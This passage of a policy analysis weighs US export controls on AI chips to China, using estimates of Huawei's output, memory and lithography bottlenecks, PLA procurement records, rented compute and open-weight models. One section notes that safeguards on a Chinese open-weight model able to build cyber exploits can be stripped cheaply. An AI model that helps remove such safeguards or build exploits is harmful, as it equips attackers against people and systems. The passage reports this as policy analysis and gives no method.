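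This argument supports keeping the controls now more than it supports having imposed them. The 2022 rule may itself have convinced Beijing that it could never rely on American suppliers, in which case resuming sales would not restore its confidence. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* takes roughly this view. It says the controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, but expresses doubt that new sales can keep China dependent on American technology.

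### More effort, but how much more output?

Critics often conflate two claims, that the controls make China try harder and that they make it produce more. There is good evidence that China is trying harder. Its 2024 chip fund was 344 billion yuan, 69 percent larger than the 2019 fund, which was 47 percent larger than the first. According to CSIS's paper on the limits of controls, Beijing until recently put most of its support into manufacturing because it assumed that Western technology would remain available. It now also spends heavily on research.

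But output also depends on what the money can buy, and the controls deny Chinese companies many of the tools and parts they need. In one of ITIF's own examples, TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in 2019. After US restrictions forced Huawei to move production to mainland China, it took until 2022 to produce the 910B, which ITIF describes as a slight improvement, and by then Nvidia was shipping the H100.

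The most detailed estimate of current output comes from a 2026 study of Huawei by Epoch AI.

| Estimated 2026 production | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip does more than six times as many calculations. Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, is therefore about 3.8 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Huang has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* disputes. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

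As with the H20, memory speed is a fair measure alongside rated speed, because a chip running a finished model spends much of its time fetching data from memory. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also links far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, but it hasn't published the figures needed to tell how well the largest systems work.

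None of this shows whether Huawei would have made more or fewer chips without the controls. The best available clue is what limits its production today.

#### Memory is the first bottleneck

The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese factories have only begun to make. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how the company copes:

| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
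|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Fewer than one in six of these chips uses Chinese HBM, and even that figure may be too high. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that in late November 2026 no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume, and Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping.

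China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has done well in ordinary memory, going from almost nothing to 5 percent of the world market in about five years and since reaching 10 percent. HBM is harder to make because several memory chips must be stacked and connected without faults. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type, by the end of 2026, even though only 20 to 30 percent of what it made was usable. The market leader, South Korea's SK Hynix, gets about 70 percent. In testing, CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation.

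The shortage has raised prices. Huawei recently increased the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and still cannot meet demand. The shortage weakens the captive-market argument in the short run, because a company that already sells everything it can make gains few extra sales when its rival leaves. It does gain from higher prices and from knowing that it will still have buyers when it has built more capacity.

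#### The foreign parts in Huawei's chips

A good deal of Huawei's recent growth came from foreign factories. Through shell companies, Huawei got TSMC to make more than two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Each Ascend 910C needs two, so this was enough for a million chips. CSIS's sources said a quarter were lost in assembly, which would leave about 750,000. Epoch AI puts Huawei's entire 2025 production at 800,000 chips. When analysts took a 910C apart, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

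Huawei had time to stockpile HBM because news of the planned restrictions leaked in August 2024, four months before they took effect. Chinese companies collected about 13 million stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Huawei therefore overtook Nvidia in China partly by using Taiwanese processors and Korean memory, which reflects poor enforcement more than Chinese manufacturing. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

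Smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. Epoch AI considered a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as China supplies to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would still be only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

#### Can SMIC make enough processors?

SMIC, which makes Huawei's Ascend processors in China, also has trouble producing working chips. In early 2025, Gregory Allen's sources told CSIS that only about 20 percent of the Ascend dies it made were fully functional. That is about 16 of the 80 or so dies on each silicon wafer, the disc on which a factory makes chips. The Financial Times had reported 40 percent, but Allen suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that worked at reduced performance.

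SMIC was then producing 20,000 wafers a month at this level of technology and aimed for 50,000 by the end of 2025. If it used all 50,000 for Huawei's AI chips, it could supply 800,000 good dies a month, enough for 400,000 Ascend 910Cs before assembly losses, or nearly five million a year. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone chips and may have missed its target, but the gap between five million and the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects for 2026 supports the view that memory is the tighter limit.

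The planned expansion also shows how equipment gets past the controls. SMIC was short of American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting materials. According to Allen's sources, it got them from three other Chinese factories, including one of Huawei's. Two of the three had told American suppliers that they would make only older kinds of chips.

Allen predicted in March 2025 that China would have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei will have made 2.3 million across 2025 and 2026, so he was right about the number, though most are much weaker than an H100. He also took seriously a promise by Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, that a network of more than 2,000 companies would make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. China could reach that target and still lack competitive AI chips, because the target covers the whole industry,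 including the older chips that Chinese factories already make well.

#### Lithography comes next

As China makes more HBM, the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei would have from Chinese suppliers alone, and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together these would give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory but get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so it would still have about 100 times as much computing power.

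The main reason is lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which export controls have kept out of China. So SMIC has to expose the same layer several times with older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei is trying to develop its own EUV machines, but Epoch AI does not expect Chinese ones until after 2030.

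Huawei hopes to get around the problem with LogicFolding, a technique that stacks one layer of circuits on another. It wants to match the density of a far more advanced factory process by 2031. It is starting with phone chips, and the first Ascend AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030. Large chips are much harder to stack. At a defect rate that leaves 70 percent of small phone dies working, only 12 percent of the largest AI dies would work. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks and only about 1 percent of the large ones would work. Nvidia is also expected to start stacking circuits in 2028, using a denser process.

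Huawei announced a new chip schedule in September 2026, after Epoch AI's study came out. The Ascend 960DT, the first chip in Huawei's next generation, is now due in early 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). An early launch would not by itself give Huawei more memory.

In an optimistic case where Chinese memory factories expand very quickly, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is 12 to 18 percent of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so the United States would keep a large relative lead. It is also 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output, and not far short of the roughly 20 million that all the leading designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. China could therefore build a large AI chip industry, as the critics predict, even if it doesn't catch up with Nvidia by 2030 as they also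 expect.

On the evidence so far, the controls have increased China's effort to build its own chip industry but held down its output of advanced AI chips. Most of the reduction in output comes from the limits on memory and lithography, which is why Allen conceded in 2022 that a ban on chips alone would have made little sense. ITIF largely agrees with him about tools and supports restricting advanced chipmaking equipment, arguing that it is easier to control "the fishing rod than the fish". The main disagreement is over whether to sell China finished chips while withholding the means to make them.

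### What American chip companies lose

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) uses an economic model to estimate that US firms would lose about $77 billion of semiconductor sales in the first year after a complete break with China, which would go far beyond the present controls. In the model, most of the lost business goes to companies in allied countries, with South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms gaining $62 billion of sales between them and Chinese firms gaining only $9 billion. This is weak evidence about AI chips, because Nvidia has few foreign rivals outside China.

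Research spending at large US and allied chip companies has not fallen so far. For CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher compared spending at 30 of these companies in the two years before and after each set of controls, using their calls with investors to identify which ones the controls had affected. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30 percent. After the October 2022 rule, affected companies raised it by 68 percent and the others by 27 percent.

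The controls are unlikely to have caused that increase. The companies that sold the restricted products, advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, also profited most from the AI boom. Those companies might have spent more with full access to China. Schumacher acknowledges the boom as a possible explanation and warns that the long-term effects remain unclear. He also cites a broader study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export controls since 1997 had reduced profits and employment at American companies.

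Allen suggests that Nvidia in particular may have lost little, because since 2022 it has had more orders than TSMC could fill. A chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for another customer, most likely an American one. Nvidia would lose more if supply caught up with demand. Toolmakers can't replace Chinese sales as easily, because few buyers outside China are building as many factories. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* concludes that the controls held China back in the short term but that, within a few years, the losses to US industry may hurt American security more than the controls help it.

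### How long does the delay need to last?

If the controls delay China, their value depends on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence, meaning systems far better than people at all intellectual work, or levels off for a long period. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when the Biden administration introduced the controls, and his co-author Tal Feldman raised this question in January 2026, and Brookings took it up a month later. If superintelligence is close and requires chips that only the United States can supply, a delay of a few years might secure a permanent advantage. If it is far off, China can use those years to build its own chip industry, while American companies give up a huge market for a temporary lead.

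Brookings favoured looser controls because it thought AI progress had reached a plateau. Progress during the rest of 2026 has proved that wrong. The argument about timing still holds, however, because it assumes only that the most important systems will arrive after China can make competitive chips.

Epoch AI's forecast suggests that this is unlikely before 2030. Someone who expects decisive advances by then can support the controls while accepting that they will eventually strengthen Chinese industry. There is much less reason to support them if those advances are expected in the 2040s, since China may have EUV machines and large-scale HBM production by then. Allen himself thought it unrealistic to expect a US lead of more than a year or two in the most advanced AI, even with extremely aggressive controls.

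Selling chips is not necessarily the better policy over a longer timescale, though. China would get the extra compute immediately, while Nvidia would keep its Chinese customers only as long as Beijing allowed.

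## Does a gap in compute become a gap in military AI?

The PLA can benefit from American chips in two ways. It can adopt models that Chinese companies trained on them, or it can buy or rent the chips for its own use. McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described both routes in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026). CSET has collected thousands of the PLA's public requests for bids.

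They conclude that more access to US compute will probably strengthen China's military AI. The requests are good evidence that the PLA wants American chips and leading Chinese models, but weaker evidence of how much it has received or how much worse off it would be without them.

### What the PLA asks for

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024. They found these requests with keyword searches and a language model, machine-translated them and read a large subset. The collection leaves out classified purchases, and the researchers saw no requests for major weapons systems. They counted virtual reality, data collection and other supporting technology as AI-related, so not every request is for an AI system.

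The PLA asked for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, and for algorithms to track objects underwater by sonar. It also wanted decision support systems, which sift information for commanders and help them choose what to do. Chinese leaders hope these systems will make up for weaknesses in the officer corps. Most budgets were small and many contractors had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests the PLA was still finding out what works.

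Some later requests name DeepSeek. In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a system that used DeepSeek to translate, extract information and analyse flight paths, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Another request was for a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attack and defence) that could work with DeepSeek and other large models.

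Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents that called for DeepSeek over six months of 2025. These are a tiny share of the notices on a platform that posts about 25,000 a day. BusinessWorld reported that Reuters could not verify all of the documents.

### Does the PLA get the chips?

The most detailed evidence on chips comes from WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WireScreen sells intelligence on Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in striking findings. It analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name specific AI chips. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records and the H100 in 58. The largest contract, worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million), was for a cluster of 474 servers. The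 buyer was the National University of Defense Technology, which had already evaded the 2015 ban on Intel's Xeon processors.

The Wire China, a news magazine, cautions that the records do not show whether restricted goods ever reached the military, although WireScreen's title says that the PLA "has been acquiring" these chips. A tender shows only that a unit wanted something, and a supplier that wins a contract may still fail to deliver. WireScreen itself reports failed tenders and supplier shortages. Some of the A100 records may also date from before the October 2022 ban.

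In 2022 Sitonholy won a contract to supply data-processing accelerators to a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, but The Wire China found no proof of delivery. Two years later the US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy for acquiring American goods for the PLA's modernisation. WireScreen's claim is therefore probably right in some cases, but counting procurement records does not measure how many chips the PLA received.

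University records are often firmer evidence, because some report completed purchases. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to the Reuters report *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). The university has been on the Entity List since 2001. The chips were for its management school, though, which makes the purchase less alarming.

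C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions procured at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It believes the true number is higher, since it counted only chips named in the documents. Buyers often include the chips in large orders for many other products, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. But the "military link" in some of its examples is loose. It describes Peking University's ties to the defence industry as indirect, and Shanghai Maritime University wanted its chips to control a container terminal remotely.

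The PLA can also rent computing power from commercial providers. Its Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera a 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) contract for computing time, according to WireScreen. The chips stay in a data centre in China and the military sends its work to them, so customs officers have no shipment to intercept. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access does little to prevent this, because the chips are already in the country.

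Renting doesn't seem to cost much either. In January 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school paid about 441,000 yuan to use a server with eight H200s for seven months, and a similar amount for a second one, according to Baptista. If the servers ran day and night, that comes to about $1.50 per chip-hour. Just over a year earlier, DeepSeek had assumed an hourly rate of $2 for the less capable H800. Rental prices may have fallen since then, but these figures give no sign that a blacklisted university had to pay a large premium.

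### How many chips does the PLA need?

These orders are very small by the standards of the AI industry:

| Purchase or request | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical, October 2026 | 2 H200s | Purchase record |
| PLA research laboratory, May 2025 | 16 H100s | Request for bids |
| Universities and institutes, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 | Procurement records |
| National University of Defense Technology cluster | Perhaps 3,800 | Contract award |
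| All chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's estimate |

The figure of 3,800 assumes eight chips in each of the 474 servers, which is common for AI servers. The contract price is about 835,000 yuan per server. Wuhan University of Technology paid 344,000 yuan for four A100s in 2026, according to Baptista, so eight A100s per server is plausible. The cluster would then equal about 1,200 H100s, or 0.2 percent of the computing power smuggled into China. Even if the United States had stopped 99 percent of that smuggling, the rest would have been enough for five such clusters.

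The PLA's actual demand for chips may be much larger, because the PLA does not publish its classified purchases, and McFaul and Bresnick say their data cannot establish the scale. But demand would have to be hundreds of times larger before the controls could directly leave the PLA short of chips.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". But PLA units keep asking for Nvidia products by name in procurement records, which contradicts the stronger form of Nvidia's claim. According to WireScreen, some units want the products inside Chinese-brand servers so that the purchase looks domestic.

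Nvidia has a better case on supply. Huawei cannot meet demand for its best chips, so "millions to spare" is an exaggeration. But the PLA needs only a small share of Huawei's output, and Beijing can give it priority over other buyers. One of the biggest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools went to 100 Trust, which builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Another Chinese company sells a military language model with 130 billion parameters that appears to need only six Huawei chips, according to China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*.

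Nvidia has also said, according to Tom's Hardware, that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than the PLA documents mention. That may be true of the largest training runs, but an army can use a model without training it. The laboratory that requested sixteen H100s wanted them for research on radar and infrared signatures, using a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and a smaller one from Alibaba. At two bytes per parameter, the DeepSeek model needs 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two can hold the model and sixteen can run eight copies.

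The controls must therefore work mainly by making China's best models worse, or by making them expensive to run on a large scale. Some evidence suggests they do both. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said Chinese AI companies were short of compute, partly because of the controls and partly because they had less capital. In December the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it. But MiniMax responded by redesigning the whole system, which it says became 55 times as efficient in two months (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*).

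### Which military tasks need a lot of compute?

Bresnick notes that several military uses of AI, particularly those involving computer vision, do not necessarily need advanced chips. A program that recognises vehicles in a drone's video may have only a few million parameters and can run on a small processor on board. It has to run there because jamming can cut the drone off from any data centre. Tighter controls would do little to stop China from building large numbers of such drones.

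Some PLA researchers want to run DeepSeek itself on small platforms. The Jamestown Foundation describes a paper arguing that the model is small enough for drones. It also describes experts at a PLA artillery academy who consider R1 too big but recommend the "more compact" V3. But both models have 671 billion parameters, which even at one byte each is more than eight H100s can hold in memory. A drone could carry only a far smaller model, so these proposals are better evidence of the PLA's enthusiasm than of what it can field.

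According to Bresnick, combining data from many sensors, running language models and supporting commanders' decisions all take more compute. Submarine detection is one example. To spot something unusual in the ocean, the PLA first needs a detailed picture of normal noise, temperature and salinity. Probasco and colleagues found that building this picture took enough data and processing for the PLA to issue separate requests for storage and computing. Submarines are an area of American strength, so a shortage of compute could matter here.

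For most of these tasks, the number of chips the PLA needs depends on how widely it wants to use the system. Heim and Huang expect the controls to have less effect on applications with a single user than on large-scale ones such as mass surveillance. One headquarters could run the 70-billion-parameter model on two H100s. If 10,000 units each wanted their own copy, they would need 20,000 H100s, or fewer if they shared. Even 20,000 is only 3 percent of the smuggled total. The national shortage would constrain the PLA only if it used much larger models, or systems that reason at length about every problem.

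A compute gap matters more for some cyber operations than for others. In January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit specified hashcat, a password-cracking program, for a set of A100-class servers, according to WireScreen. Password cracking with hashcat involves no AI, and extra chips are of limited help. Seven times as many chips can try seven times as many passwords, but each extra random character can multiply the number of possibilities by 95. When searching for unknown flaws in software, though, a better model can find ones that a weaker model would miss however long it ran. The quality of China's best models probably matters more for this work than for anything else on the PLA's list.

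### What open-weight models change

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' parameters. The PLA can download the models, run them on its own servers and adapt them without asking permission or paying for the original training.

A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee gives an example from hacking. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. The committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in cybersecurity. By their own dates, the lag was about five months, so the lead had shrunk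 but not vanished. It matters more that any army or criminal could now get, for free, a capability that an American company had withheld.

The PLA can also use American open-weight models. Chip controls have no effect on these, because American companies train them and then give them away. Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks security threats, judged it very likely that the PLA uses models from Meta and other foreign developers for intelligence work. Even the "DeepSeek-70B" in the request for sixteen H100s is probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further.

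Open publication also helps Chinese developers get more out of the compute they have, because they can build on one another's work. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that this lets China innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of chips. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

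Open weights weaken the link between compute and military AI but do not remove it. The PLA still needs chips to run the models, and it can download only what somebody has published. The strongest American models are closed, so the PLA has to wait for a Chinese company to match them, and that company needs compute. If export controls slow the company down, they also delay the PLA.

### How fast do the two militaries adopt AI?

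A better model gives American forces an advantage only once they use it. Probasco and colleagues warn that US companies' lead in generative AI does not mean the US military will outdo the PLA in putting AI to use.

A military that is slow to adopt new models can lose most or all of a lead of several months. Suppose that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, the average since 2023, and that the PLA takes six months to bring a new model into service. It will then have an equivalent system 13 months after the American model appears. US forces would be one month ahead if they took a year to bring the American model into service, and one month behind if they took 14 months. The adoption times for both militaries are invented for illustration.

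A company can deliver a prototype in six months that no unit ever uses, so the PLA's short contracts may not mean that it puts AI into use quickly. Probasco and colleagues found no evidence on whether or not the requests produced working systems. Many of the requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes young companies. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese defence institutes have also reported problems with DeepSeek, including unstable response times and overly aggressive choices of target.

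Official American assessments don't settle whether the gap in compute has become a gap in military AI. In its December 2025 report to Congress, the Pentagon said that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones in 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2025). It also judged that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities for "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's term for warfare that uses AI throughout weapons, command and logistics, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*. In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called the compute gap substantial and attributed it largely to the controls, according to Stan's *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (2026). That judgement is about chips, and the commission's main military finding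 was that the PLA is trying to get more of them.

There is no public measure of the gap in military AI, so no one can show from public evidence whether the controls have preserved a US military lead.

Bresnick supports strict controls but calls them "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". He wants US forces to use that time to experiment with AI and quickly adopt what works. He also wants them to protect themselves against Chinese AI-enabled sensors and surveillance, and prepare for opponents who feed false data to the systems that commanders consult. Those preparations would be useful even if China got all the chips it wanted.
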